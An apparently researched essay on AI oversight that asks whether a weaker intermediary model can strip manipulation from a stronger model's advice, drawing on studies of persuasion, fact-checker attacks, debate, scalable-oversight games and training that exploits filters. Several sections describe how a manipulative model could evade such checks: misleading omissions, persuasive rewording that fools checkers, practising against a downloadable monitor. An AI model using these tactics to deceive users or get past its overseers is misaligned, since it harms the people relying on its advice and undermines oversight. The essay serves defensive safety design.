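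A guard enforces a rule that people wrote in advance, and software can determine whether a message obeys it. The best-known such rule, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published in 1973, forbids a program to read data above its own level of secrecy or write data to a lower one. Nobody has a comparable rule for manipulation. The same words, "Sign today", are pressure if the offer runs until the end of next month and useful advice if it expires tonight.

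Even military systems have trouble with the kind of editing the intermediary does all the time, where deciding what to let through requires judgement. An analyst who edits a top-secret report into a less secret version needs software that can move information to a lower classification level, which the Bell-LaPadula rule forbids. Designers have to make it a trusted exception, and the rule doesn't specify what the software should let through.

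Labeling data by how trustworthy it is does not solve the problem either. In 1975, Ken Biba reversed the secrecy rule to protect reliable data from unreliable data. In one version of his model, anything produced from several sources is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy of them. Software can apply this rule to an email address, but if a manager reads the strong model's recommendation and then chooses a supplier, the choice draws on an untrusted source. Under a strict version of the rule, the order would also be untrusted, so the manager could never act on the advice.

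Designers can still write rules against particular kinds of manipulation. Requiring every factual claim to match a record in the suppliers' files would stop the invented audit. Requiring every recommendation of a seal to include its failure rate at the buyer's water temperature would stop the most harmful omission, but only if the designers already knew that temperature mattered.

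## What does the intermediary cost, and would a simple warning do as well?

An intermediary handles every message, and most messages from most models are harmless, so its drawbacks mostly affect honest advice. It may change what the advice means or lose the details that made it expert. It also takes time and money and adds its own bias. Telling readers that the adviser may be trying to persuade them is a much cheaper protection, and it has worked surprisingly well in political experiments.

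### Changed meaning

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, measured how much models change a text when asked to edit it. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021 and then revised after an expert commented on each draft. They gave the same drafts and comments to three small commercial models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), with instructions that ranged from fixing the grammar to expanding the essay, so they could compare each model's edits with the student's own revisions.

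The students' revisions typically changed the amount of emotional language by less than 5%, while the models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used at least 40% more adjectives and about a third to a half fewer pronouns. The students' revisions moved the essays' meaning in many different directions, but all three models moved it towards support for self-driving cars.

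One student argued that the benefits of the cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, so the reason no longer supported the conclusion. If it made the same mistake in advice about pump seals, the purchasing manager would read that A's failures in hot water don't outweigh its lower price.

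The figures on emotion probably overstate the problem for an intermediary, which would be instructed to tone a message down. Inoshita's system was instructed to do this and did reduce emotional language. The reversed argument is more worrying, because a careful instruction did not prevent it. Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent, but their evidence is mainly examples, so the rate in ordinary editing is uncertain.

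They also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. People who let the model write much of their essay were 69% more likely to take no side than people without a model. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those with weak opinions may have relied on it more. If models do make text more neutral, an intermediary could turn a well-founded recommendation of supplier B into a remark that both suppliers have their strengths.

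### Lost expertise and lost confidence levels

An expert's answer often depends on a condition that looks like a minor detail. Suppose an honest strong model writes that B's seals are made of EPDM, a rubber that tolerates hot water but swells in mineral oil, so the fitters must use silicone grease. A weaker model that shortens this answer might mention the hot water but omit the instruction about grease. The manager would then buy the right seals, but the fitters would ruin them with mineral-oil grease.

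Readers also need to know how sure the adviser is. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance reduced the variation in how confident different writers seemed to readers, from a standard deviation of 24.1 points to 20.5. A strong model's advice may express certainty about a price and doubt about how long a seal will last. If the intermediary states both in the same tone, the manager can't tell which claim to check. Designers could have the strong model give its confidence as a number and use ordinary software to copy that number into the final text, though a manipulative model would misstate it.

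Correcting one distortion can make a text worse in other ways. When Röttger and colleagues selected AI drafts that made writers look less extreme, the drafts also lost about 27% of the clarity that AI assistance had added and 17% of the apparent knowledge. The share of writers who preferred the AI version to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. An intermediary that sends the least persuasive of several paraphrases would probably cause similar losses, since readers tend to find clear and confident writing persuasive.

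### A second slant

The intermediary has its own slant, which affects everyone who uses it. A manager who distrusts one strong model can ask another, but if the same intermediary edits both answers, both will have that slant.

Readers are unlikely to notice an intermediary's slant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which people wrote short essays with a writing assistant that researchers had deliberately biased. Their views moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, and even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. About three quarters of those who had the assistant's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. An intermediary's accidental slant would probably be weaker, but it would affect far more decisions.

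A company can at least test the intermediary for bias between suppliers. It could write pairs of messages that are identical except that the suppliers' names are swapped, pass both through the intermediary and check whether it regularly cuts more of one supplier's case. The same test works for political parties or medical treatments. It would not catch a preference for one type of argument, such as a tendency to keep prices and drop technical conditions.

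### When a weaker model improves an answer

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) provided the strongest early evidence that a small model can improve a large one's output. They trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and attached them to 11 other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On two sets of safety questions, the 7-billion-parameter corrector raised the average rating of the answers by 21.9% for helpfulness and 23.8% for harmlessness. The paper's higher figure for helpfulness, 68.9%, matches the average on two sets of dialogue tasks.

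Correcting can be easier than answering because most of a good answer needs no change. The corrector sees the question and the finished answer, copies what is acceptable and changes the rest. Ji and colleagues first trained their corrector to copy answers exactly, then trained it on pairs of original and improved answers, so it never had to learn to write a whole answer from the question alone.

The results for GPT-4 suggest where that advantage ends.

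| Corrector's size (parameters) | Empathy | Reasoning about dialogue | Harmlessness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | +26.0% | +2.3% | +28.9% | −0.5% |
| 7 billion | +27.7% | +6.2% | +26.9% | −1.2% |
| 13 billion | +42.6% | +9.7% | +22.6% | −0.2% |

The correctors made GPT-4's answers kinder and safer and improved its reasoning a little, but they did not make it more truthful. A small model can recognise a cold or dangerous reply without knowing much about the subject, but it can't supply a fact it doesn't have. In the supplier message, it can recognise the compliment without knowing much about the subject, but fixing the problem with the audit requires a fact it doesn't have.

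The correctors had also been trained on improved answers written by better-informed teachers, namely human annotators, GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A company that trained its intermediary this way would have to make sure the teacher was not the model it distrusts.

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is an extension by three of the same researchers and a new colleague, not an independent replication. They observed that the original method depends heavily on the corrector's own ability when a task is difficult. In *Stream Aligner*, the corrector edits one sentence at a time and the large model continues from the edited text. A 2-billion-parameter corrector improved a 70-billion-parameter model's helpfulness by up to 41.2% and its harmlessness by up to 36.0%. In mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter corrector added 3.5% to a 70-billion-parameter model's performance.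 The drawback is that a manipulative model receives each edit as it writes and can adapt its next sentence.

Later work is less encouraging about review in general. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) tested 96 pairings in which one model answered and another reviewed the answer. The pair beat the stronger model working alone in only nine. Eight of those had a weaker model reviewing a stronger one, so a weak reviewer can help, but all nine were in mathematics or general knowledge. In one programming test, a 3-billion-parameter reviewer lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 12 percentage points.

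A weak model may do less damage if it only comments on the strong model's answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model that solved 40% of 60 problems from two years of a difficult mathematics competition criticised the answers of a strong model that solved 71.67%. The strong model then revised its own work and reached 75%, a gain equivalent to two problems. Leaving the revision to the strong model preserves its expertise, but also lets it decide what the final answer says. That arrangement is better when the adviser is honest, but a manipulative adviser could accept the criticism of its tone and keep the false audit.

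### Delay and money

The computing needed to write a word is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a 7-billion-parameter intermediary rewriting the output of a 70-billion-parameter model would add about a tenth to the computing needed for each answer. For more thorough protection, the intermediary could write 11 answers of its own for comparison, which would more than double the computing. Telephoning an auditor would cost far more than either.

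Delay may bother users more than the cost does. Chatbots normally display an answer while they write it. If the strong model takes six seconds to write an answer and the intermediary has to read all of it before editing, the manager waits at least six seconds for the first word. Editing sentence by sentence shortens the wait, but the intermediary can't check for omissions until it has read the whole message.

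### Which kinds of work can bear the cost

Damage matters less when someone can find it before acting on the output. A programmer can test code that has passed through an intermediary, and a small, well-understood program can check a proof written in a formal language, but there is rarely such a test for advice.

| Work | Check available after filtering | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | Run the tests | Harmful behaviour that no test triggers |
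| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | A theorem that differs from the one the reader needed |
| Choosing a supplier | Order a trial batch | Faults that take a year to appear |
| Medical or legal advice | Ask a second expert | A condition that neither the intermediary nor the expert noticed was missing |
| Business strategy | Usually none in time | Whether another plan would have worked better |

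For code and proofs, it is probably safest for the intermediary to delete the strong model's commentary, where most attempts to influence the programmer would be, and leave the work itself unedited. Sending the code to the tests unedited could avoid a 12-point loss of accuracy in programming. Passing the tests doesn't make the code trustworthy, though, because a strong model could hide a security flaw that they miss.

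Medical, legal and strategic advice is harder to rewrite because the user needs the explanation itself. A doctor needs to know why a drug is unsuitable, and a lawyer needs the exact exception to a rule. A weaker rewriter can garble either in a sentence that still looks right. Even AI summaries of ordinary news contradict their source about once in every 40 sentences, and a contract or prescription has more details to get wrong. In these fields, an intermediary should copy numbers, conditions and exceptions word for word and edit only the text around them. This would preserve most of the expertise, but also most of the factual persuasion, including any misleading facts.

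### What happens to a sound argument

Some persuasion is useful. A chatbot can talk people out of a conspiracy theory as well as into one, and an intermediary that weakened both kinds of persuasion equally would leave more people with false beliefs.

The methods differ in how much they weaken sound arguments. Paraphrasing should do little harm, because most of a sound argument's force seems to come from facts that a good paraphrase keeps. Claim checking may even favour the truth, because restricting GPT-4o to accurate claims weakened its case for conspiracy theories far more than its case against them. Summarising removes evidence from good and bad arguments alike. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found complaints about insufficient evidence and a lack of depth among people the AI had failed to persuade. A summary would give more readers reason to make those complaints.

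A warning can also weaken a truthful message. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 was told to stay truthful and tried to correct the belief over three rounds of conversation. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party.

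Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Among people who had held the belief strongly, the share who abandoned it completely dropped from 34.4% without the warning to 22.1% with it. Warned participants also trusted AI slightly less afterwards and were less willing to have it challenge their opinions again. They kept engaging with the model, and wrote more and argued back more. A warning against manipulation is supposed to have that effect, but in this case they were arguing against a model that was right.

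### Labels and warnings

The simplest notice tells readers that an AI wrote the text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy. They told some that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The label made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who was told that an AI wrote the message believed it.

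A label may fail because it tells people nothing new. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this with a live chatbot and 1,500 British adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. At least 98% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without a label, and a prominent AI label did not change the chatbot's persuasive effect. A notice that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its purpose, halved that effect.

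A warning can't quote a strong model's instructions when the model's aims come from its own training, but it may not need to. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short general notice in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The notice said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives other than informing people, and may present information selectively.

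In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which argued from facts or appealed to emotion. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle. Some of these participants were told which side the model had been instructed to argue.

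The general warning reduced the change in people's views by 45.9% (plausible range 33% to 58%). Across both the general warning and the warnings that named the model's side, the reduction was 48.1%. Naming the side made no detectable difference. The researchers pooled percentages because the change without a warning varied widely between topics. Pooled in points, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

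| Notice | What people discussed or read | Persuasive effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI wrote this" | A policy message | None detected |
| "You are talking to an AI" | British policy, with a chatbot | None detected |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | British policy, with a chatbot | About 50% |
| AI may persuade or select facts | American politics, with a chatbot | About 46% |
| AI is biased against your party | Truthful corrections of economic errors | 23% to 28% |

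The 46% may be an underestimate. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even without a conversation. In these experiments that drift counted as persuasion, and a warning can't remove it. But the 46% could instead be too high if some warned participants reported less change because they did not want to seem gullible.

Taken at face value, a one-paragraph warning before a conversation removes more political persuasion than rewriting every message probably would, since the estimates for rewording and for heavy cutting reach only 17% and 30%. These figures come from different experiments, so the ranking is tentative. But a warning costs almost nothing, can't garble a technical condition, and doesn't require a second model to edit the text. An intermediary that only paraphrases would have to do much better than existing evidence suggests to justify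 its cost.

#### The cost to accurate information

General trust in AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100 in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, which was not statistically significant. They did not test whether warned people still accept accurate corrections, and they list this as a question for future work. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, partisan warnings did weaken an accurate correction, though a neutral warning would probably have weakened it less. Their two partisan warnings weakened the correction significantly more than a note that AI models have biases which their developers try to correct.

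As a rough calculation, suppose a single warning removed 46% of the effect of manipulative conversations and 28% of the effect of honest ones, and that both kinds changed beliefs equally. Showing it in every conversation would make people's beliefs more accurate overall only if more than 38% of the conversations were manipulative (0.28 ÷ 0.74). A milder warning would lower that threshold, and so would counting a manipulated decision as worse than a missed correction. If manipulation is rare, it makes more sense to warn people only about decisions where it would do serious harm, or when a detector has found something suspicious.

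Another problem is that people may get used to a disclosure, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution. All these participants saw theirs for only one conversation. A purchasing manager who saw the same paragraph every morning might stop reading it within a week.

### What a warned reader still cannot detect

A warning gives readers a reason to doubt but doesn't help them decide which claims to doubt. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants were not significantly more persuasive when they argued for true claims than for false ones. Participants had answered only 49% of the initial questions correctly, so they often knew too little to recognise an error, and a warning to be careful would not have given them that knowledge.

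Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many readers will therefore accept a claim they could have disproved in a few minutes, even when the message carries a warning.

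Some influence doesn't feel like persuasion. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that warning people about a writing assistant's bias, before or after they wrote with it, did not reduce its effect. The assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions shown as static text, apparently because people worked its views into their own writing. A manager who asks the strong model to help draft the case for a purchase may likewise end up defending an argument that feels like their own.

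With the supplier message, a warning might well help the manager resist the pressure to "sign today" and prompt them to ask who carried out the audit, but it would not reveal the returns data.

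## How large a capability gap can the arrangement survive?

An intermediary that has read the suppliers' files could tell the manager about the returns data only if it understands why the data matter. As the capability gap grows, the strong model can find more facts whose importance the intermediary misses. There are no direct tests of such filtering, so the nearest evidence on the gap comes from experiments in which weaker models judged, checked or answered stronger ones.

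### Why one score cannot describe the gap

A single general score, such as a rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, is a poor measure of the gap because filtering draws on several abilities that need not rise together. The intermediary needs knowledge of the subject, such as what hot water does to rubber. It also needs skill at persuasion, including the ability to predict how a message will affect a reader and to resist the message itself. The strong model may also have learned which phrasings the intermediary accepts without question, and the intermediary may know which tricks the strong model tends to use.

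Skill at persuasion doesn't reduce to a single number. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents ask an overseeing model to approve a proposal it had good reason to refuse, in reviews of data protection, code and research methods. No clear ranking of persuaders emerged, and how well a model did depended on the setting and on which model was overseeing it.

Knowing the other model's weaknesses can matter more than general ability. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) used a model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite claims in 15 persuasive styles without changing whether they were true. Fact-checking models then judged the rewritten claims. The table shows how often the main checker judged short claims correctly when it had the correct evidence.

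| Wording of the claim | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Original | 94% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91% |
| Persuasive, style chosen at random | 76% |
| Persuasive, worst style for this checker | 16% |

The same model wrote both sets of persuasive claims, so greater capability can't explain the fall from 76% to 16%. In the last row, the attacker could try every version on the checker and keep the most damaging one.

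An attacker can gain this advantage with little insight, mainly by making many attempts and seeing the results. With evidence available, a randomly chosen style made the checker accept a false claim about 7% of the time. If each of the 15 styles had an independent 7% chance, at least one would succeed 66% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁵). The actual figure was 76%. For a set of longer claims, the same calculation gives 45%, and the actual figure was 43%.

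A company should avoid giving the strong model a copy of the intermediary to practise on. That is difficult if the intermediary is a model that anyone can download. Keeping the intermediary's instructions secret and limiting the number of drafts would help, but the developer could still have trained the strong model against the same downloadable model.

### What each operation depends on

| Operation | Ability it depends on most | What happens as the gap grows |
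|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | Command of language | Still removes flattery and pressure, but garbles more technical detail |
| Summarising | Judging what is relevant to the question | The strong model gains more influence over which claims survive |
| Checking claims | Knowledge, or sources the intermediary can understand | Claims too technical to check become more common |
| Veto | Predicting a message's effect on the reader | Subtle messages pass more often |
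| Spotting omissions | Knowledge of the subject, plus suspicion of the strong model's aims | Fails at the first missing fact whose importance the intermediary doesn't see |

These are inferences from what each task requires. Neutral rewriting should work across the largest gap, because the intermediary applies the same instruction to every message and doesn't have to work out which sentences are manipulative. It can recognise "You clearly know this market better than most buyers" as a compliment however capable the model that wrote it. A wider gap would mainly make the rewrites less useful, because the intermediary would drop more technical conditions, such as the instruction about silicone grease.

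Claim checking can still work when the intermediary knows less than the strong model, as long as the intermediary can find the right source and understand it. A strong model can exploit this limit by basing its argument on claims the intermediary can't understand, such as how a change in the rubber's chemistry affects wear. The intermediary can mark those claims as unchecked, but if most of an expert answer is unchecked, the manager learns little from it.

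Omissions require the most capability from the intermediary. Given only the technical sheet that names A's rubber, it has to see why the material matters, realise that the strong model had a reason not to mention it, and resist a reassuring account of A's long experience. The strong model also chooses which fact to leave out, so it can succeed if there is even one important fact that the intermediary doesn't understand.

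### The intermediary can be persuaded too

The message can mislead the intermediary, which reads it before the manager does. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which three language models were asked to defend wrong but plausible answers to commonsense questions. People rated each wrong answer from 1 to 5 before and after reading the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53, while the other two models' explanations raised it by 0.1 or less. Three other models also rated the answers, and two of them became more convinced.

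Weaker models seem easier to mislead. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had seven models try to talk each other out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Weaker targets were clearly more likely to give in, while the persuader's ability mattered much less. This suggests that a company would gain more from using a more resistant intermediary than it would lose from using a somewhat stronger adviser.

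That finding may not hold in longer exchanges. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models were more persuasive and that their lead widened over several turns. With a single message, the models' average persuasion gains ranged from almost nothing to 0.23 on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 1.27 when it could adapt to the target's replies. An intermediary that questions the strong model at length therefore gives it more chances to use its advantage. Asking a few specific questions and checking the answers elsewhere looks safer than an open-ended discussion.

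A model's size only roughly predicts how well it resists persuasion. In Suttle and Lillis's *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided 15 difficult court cases from the facts alone, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite side and decided again.

| Judging models | Share of decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Large closed models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1) | 7–19% |
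| Small models, open and closed | 29–86% |
| Large open models (DeepSeek, Qwen3-32B) | 74–93% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 29% of its decisions in its basic mode, while several other small models changed more than 80%. Appeal judges had disagreed on these cases, so a changed decision isn't necessarily a mistake. But small models differ enough that a company should test several before choosing one.

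The same experiment points to a risk for intermediaries that write an independent answer first. When the prompt included the model's own earlier decision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 55% of trials, compared with 11% without the reminder. The reminder made GPT-5.1 less likely to change its decision. Some models apparently treat a challenge to their answer as a request to give in. It may be safer to have a separate copy of the intermediary compare the two answers fact by fact than to ask the original whether it stands by its answer.

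Overseers in *Inter-Agent Influence* resisted coercion much better than deception. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and nearly always judged the case on its merits. Telling the agent to deceive raised approval by about 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion. Part of each increase may come from extra attempts, because these agents could keep arguing after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. Smith and colleagues conclude that resisting open pressure is little assurance against deception. An intermediary that ignores pressure to sign today might therefore still believe a false claim about an audit.

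Persuasive wording can also make a checker reject true claims. Leite and colleagues gave their main checker the correct evidence, but it still rejected 39% to 45% of the persuasively reworded true claims that it had judged correctly in their original wording. An intermediary with this weakness might delete A's real delivery time because the strong model described it vividly.

One remedy is to have another model restate each claim in plain words and show the checker only the restatement, much as designers of AI assistants keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. The checker's 91% accuracy on neutral paraphrases suggests that this could work, but those paraphrases came from plain claims, and it is harder to remove persuasive wording without losing the claim.

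### What an Elo rating predicts

The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. If the strong model's rating at a game exceeds the intermediary's by *D* points:

intermediary's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% with a 200-point deficit, about 9% with a 400-point deficit and 1% with an 800-point deficit.

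These ratings apply to one game, and a lead in general ability doesn't carry over to it point for point. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a model's rating at the game against its general ability as a line with three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all and improvement makes no difference. Above that level, its rating at the game rises steadily until it plays about as well as the game allows. Suppose two models with the same general ability are evenly matched at the game, and each 100 points of general ability add 50 points at the game. A 400-point general lead then becomes a 200-point lead at the game, and the weaker model wins 24% of the time, instead of the 9% it would win if the full lead carried over.

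Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to prevent it. They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general capability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a group discussion | 13.5% |
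| Backdoor code | Notice that a program contains a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The estimates assume that developers can bridge the gap in stages, with each approved model overseeing a somewhat stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, and the estimates use the number of stages that gives the best result. They also assume that trends among models available by early 2025 continue.

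Debate looks by far the safest, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not win more often, presumably because they faced equally capable opponents. In the code game, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, though they didn't hide them any better.

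### Weaker judges in recent debates

In a debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. In a simpler arrangement called consultancy, one strong model argues for one answer. The manager's position is closer to consultancy, because the manager has one adviser and nobody to argue for supplier B.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with consultancy in a study of 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. The questions were about little-known technologies, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken view. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a consultant, which argued for the wrong answer in some sessions and the right one in others, had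 no detectable effect (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Weaker models gained less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. After a consultancy, which involves only one adviser, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. A weak intermediary that relies on one strong adviser may therefore become less accurate.

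*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found conditions under which an opposing voice does help. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the arguments instead of testing them. One of these judges checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

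Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. Nearly all of this benefit came from the critic's first comment, with little from further rounds of argument. An intermediary could therefore get one independent critique of the supplier's message and check each objection.

Finding a trustworthy critic is difficult. In these experiments, the critic was another copy of the strong model, and neither copy had a hidden aim. A copy of a manipulative adviser might share its aim and approve the message. A critic from another developer is less likely to share that aim, but the company then has two strong models that might be manipulative.

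The best procedure may also depend on the size of the gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a format in which two strong models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this format improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results slightly worse. Weak judges apparently find it easier to follow an agreed chain of reasoning than to decide who is right in a dispute. However, a company that thinks the two strong models might collude would not want them to cooperate.

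### How filtering differs from these games

The games have a winner and a loser, but a filter can partly succeed, so a 9% chance of winning doesn't mean that an intermediary removes 9% of the manipulation. Neutral rewriting doesn't require the intermediary to identify a deceiver. If the original message would move the manager 13 points towards supplier A and the filtered one moves them 8, the manager is better protected even though the intermediary never identified the strong model's goal.

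The manager also makes the final decision and may know things that neither model does. Most messages in ordinary use are honest, whereas every game includes an opponent. An overseer can do well at Mafia by suspecting everyone, but an intermediary that did the same would block a lot of good advice.

The strong model has other advantages. It can choose when to manipulate, and it may not need to convince the manager. A message that leaves the manager undecided until the cheaper offer is about to expire could be enough.

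For these reasons, Elo results are more useful for identifying tasks to avoid than for predicting the share of manipulation removed. A designer should prefer tasks on which the weaker model starts with an advantage and gains more from each improvement than the strong model does. Such tasks probably include matching a price to a record in the files, but not guessing what the strong model has left out.

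### Blind spots that related models share

A company will often choose its intermediary from the same family as the strong model, perhaps an older version it has already tested. The two models may have been trained on much of the same text with similar methods, so they may overlook the same things. If neither has learned that a certain rubber hardens in hot water, the harm is accidental and nobody notices it. If the strong model has since learned this, it may also be able to tell that the intermediary hasn't.

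Adding more intermediaries from the same family may not solve this, because they may miss the same messages. Suppose each of two intermediaries misses 20 of 100 manipulative messages. If their mistakes were independent, only 4 messages would get past both. But if the second misses 15 of the 20 that the first misses, adding it only reduces the number missed from 20 to 15.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of models that judged a debate and then discussed it. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion changed their accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%, a difference that could be chance. Panels drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In the mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer less often than a wrong one (11.1% against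 27.8%). The researchers also gave the mixed judges different personal backgrounds in their instructions, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference.

This is a reason to use an intermediary from a different developer, and to have models answer separately rather than discuss until they agree. Even models from different developers could come to share more weaknesses if developers increasingly train their models on each other's output.

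### Training on what gets through

The gap can also widen because of how developers train the strong model. Suppose a developer trains it on readers' reactions, such as ratings, purchases or whether they followed the advice, and those readers see only filtered text. The model gets no reward for a compliment that the intermediary deletes, but it may get one for a misleading selection of true facts that reaches the reader. Training then shifts the model towards whatever the intermediary fails to remove.

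The numbers in this example are invented and based on the assumption that the intermediary removes all the influence from tone and none from the selection of facts.

| | Influence from tone (points) | Influence from selected facts (points) | Effect without filter | Effect with filter | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| After training | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10% |

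Without a filter, the strong model is no more persuasive than before, so a test on its original messages would show no change. The messages also look better because they contain less flattery and pressure, but the protection has lost three quarters of its value. This can happen without the strong model knowing that an intermediary exists or intending anything.

There is some evidence that training against a weak judge teaches models to exploit it. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained with a weaker model as judge learned to do this, though they also became more accurate at mathematics. Models may have considerable room to learn such exploitation, since Hackenburg's team made models more persuasive by selecting among their drafts, which hardly increased the number of factual claims.

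Developers can keep filtered conversations out of the training data, as the original proposal assumes they will. A company that rents its strong model may be unable to confirm that the supplier does this. It could at least remeasure the share of manipulation removed after each update, using messages from the new model rather than stored ones. Rewards based on results, such as whether the seals were still working a year later, would be harder to exploit than rewards based on readers' immediate reactions, but they arrive too late for most training.

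### A test with people

Researchers could measure much of this directly by asking participants to act as purchasing managers and choose between invented suppliers. The researchers would write the supplier files themselves, so they would know which choice is right, and nobody would lose money on a bad one. A strong model told to promote the worse supplier would write the advice. It should be free to mislead by omission as well as by false claims, since a weak intermediary is most likely to fail on omissions.

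Participants would rate both suppliers from 0 to 100, receive their version of the advice, rate the suppliers again and place an order. The ratings would be used to calculate the share of the manipulation removed, and the orders would show whether people did the task well.

| What participants receive | Intermediaries | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, only the files | None | 1 |
| The original message | None | 1 |
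| A paraphrase | Weak, medium and nearly as strong as the adviser | 3 |
| A summary | The same three | 3 |
| A message with its claims checked | The same three | 3 |

Before the experiment, the researchers should test each intermediary's knowledge of pumps and seals and, separately, its resistance to one-sided arguments. They could then see which ability predicts the results, which they couldn't do if they ranked the intermediaries by general score.

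#### How many people it needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 4 points between two groups, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Four points is about 30% of the 13-point effect that AI persuaders had in the policy experiments. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people per group is:

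*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 4² = 392

About 390 people per group would also be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who order the right seals. The 11 groups would need about 4,300 people. To measure how much usefulness is kept, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with an honest adviser for every group except the one that gets no advice, for a total of 21 groups and about 8,200 people. That is only somewhat more than the 6,923 people whom Hackenburg's team tried to persuade in four experiments.

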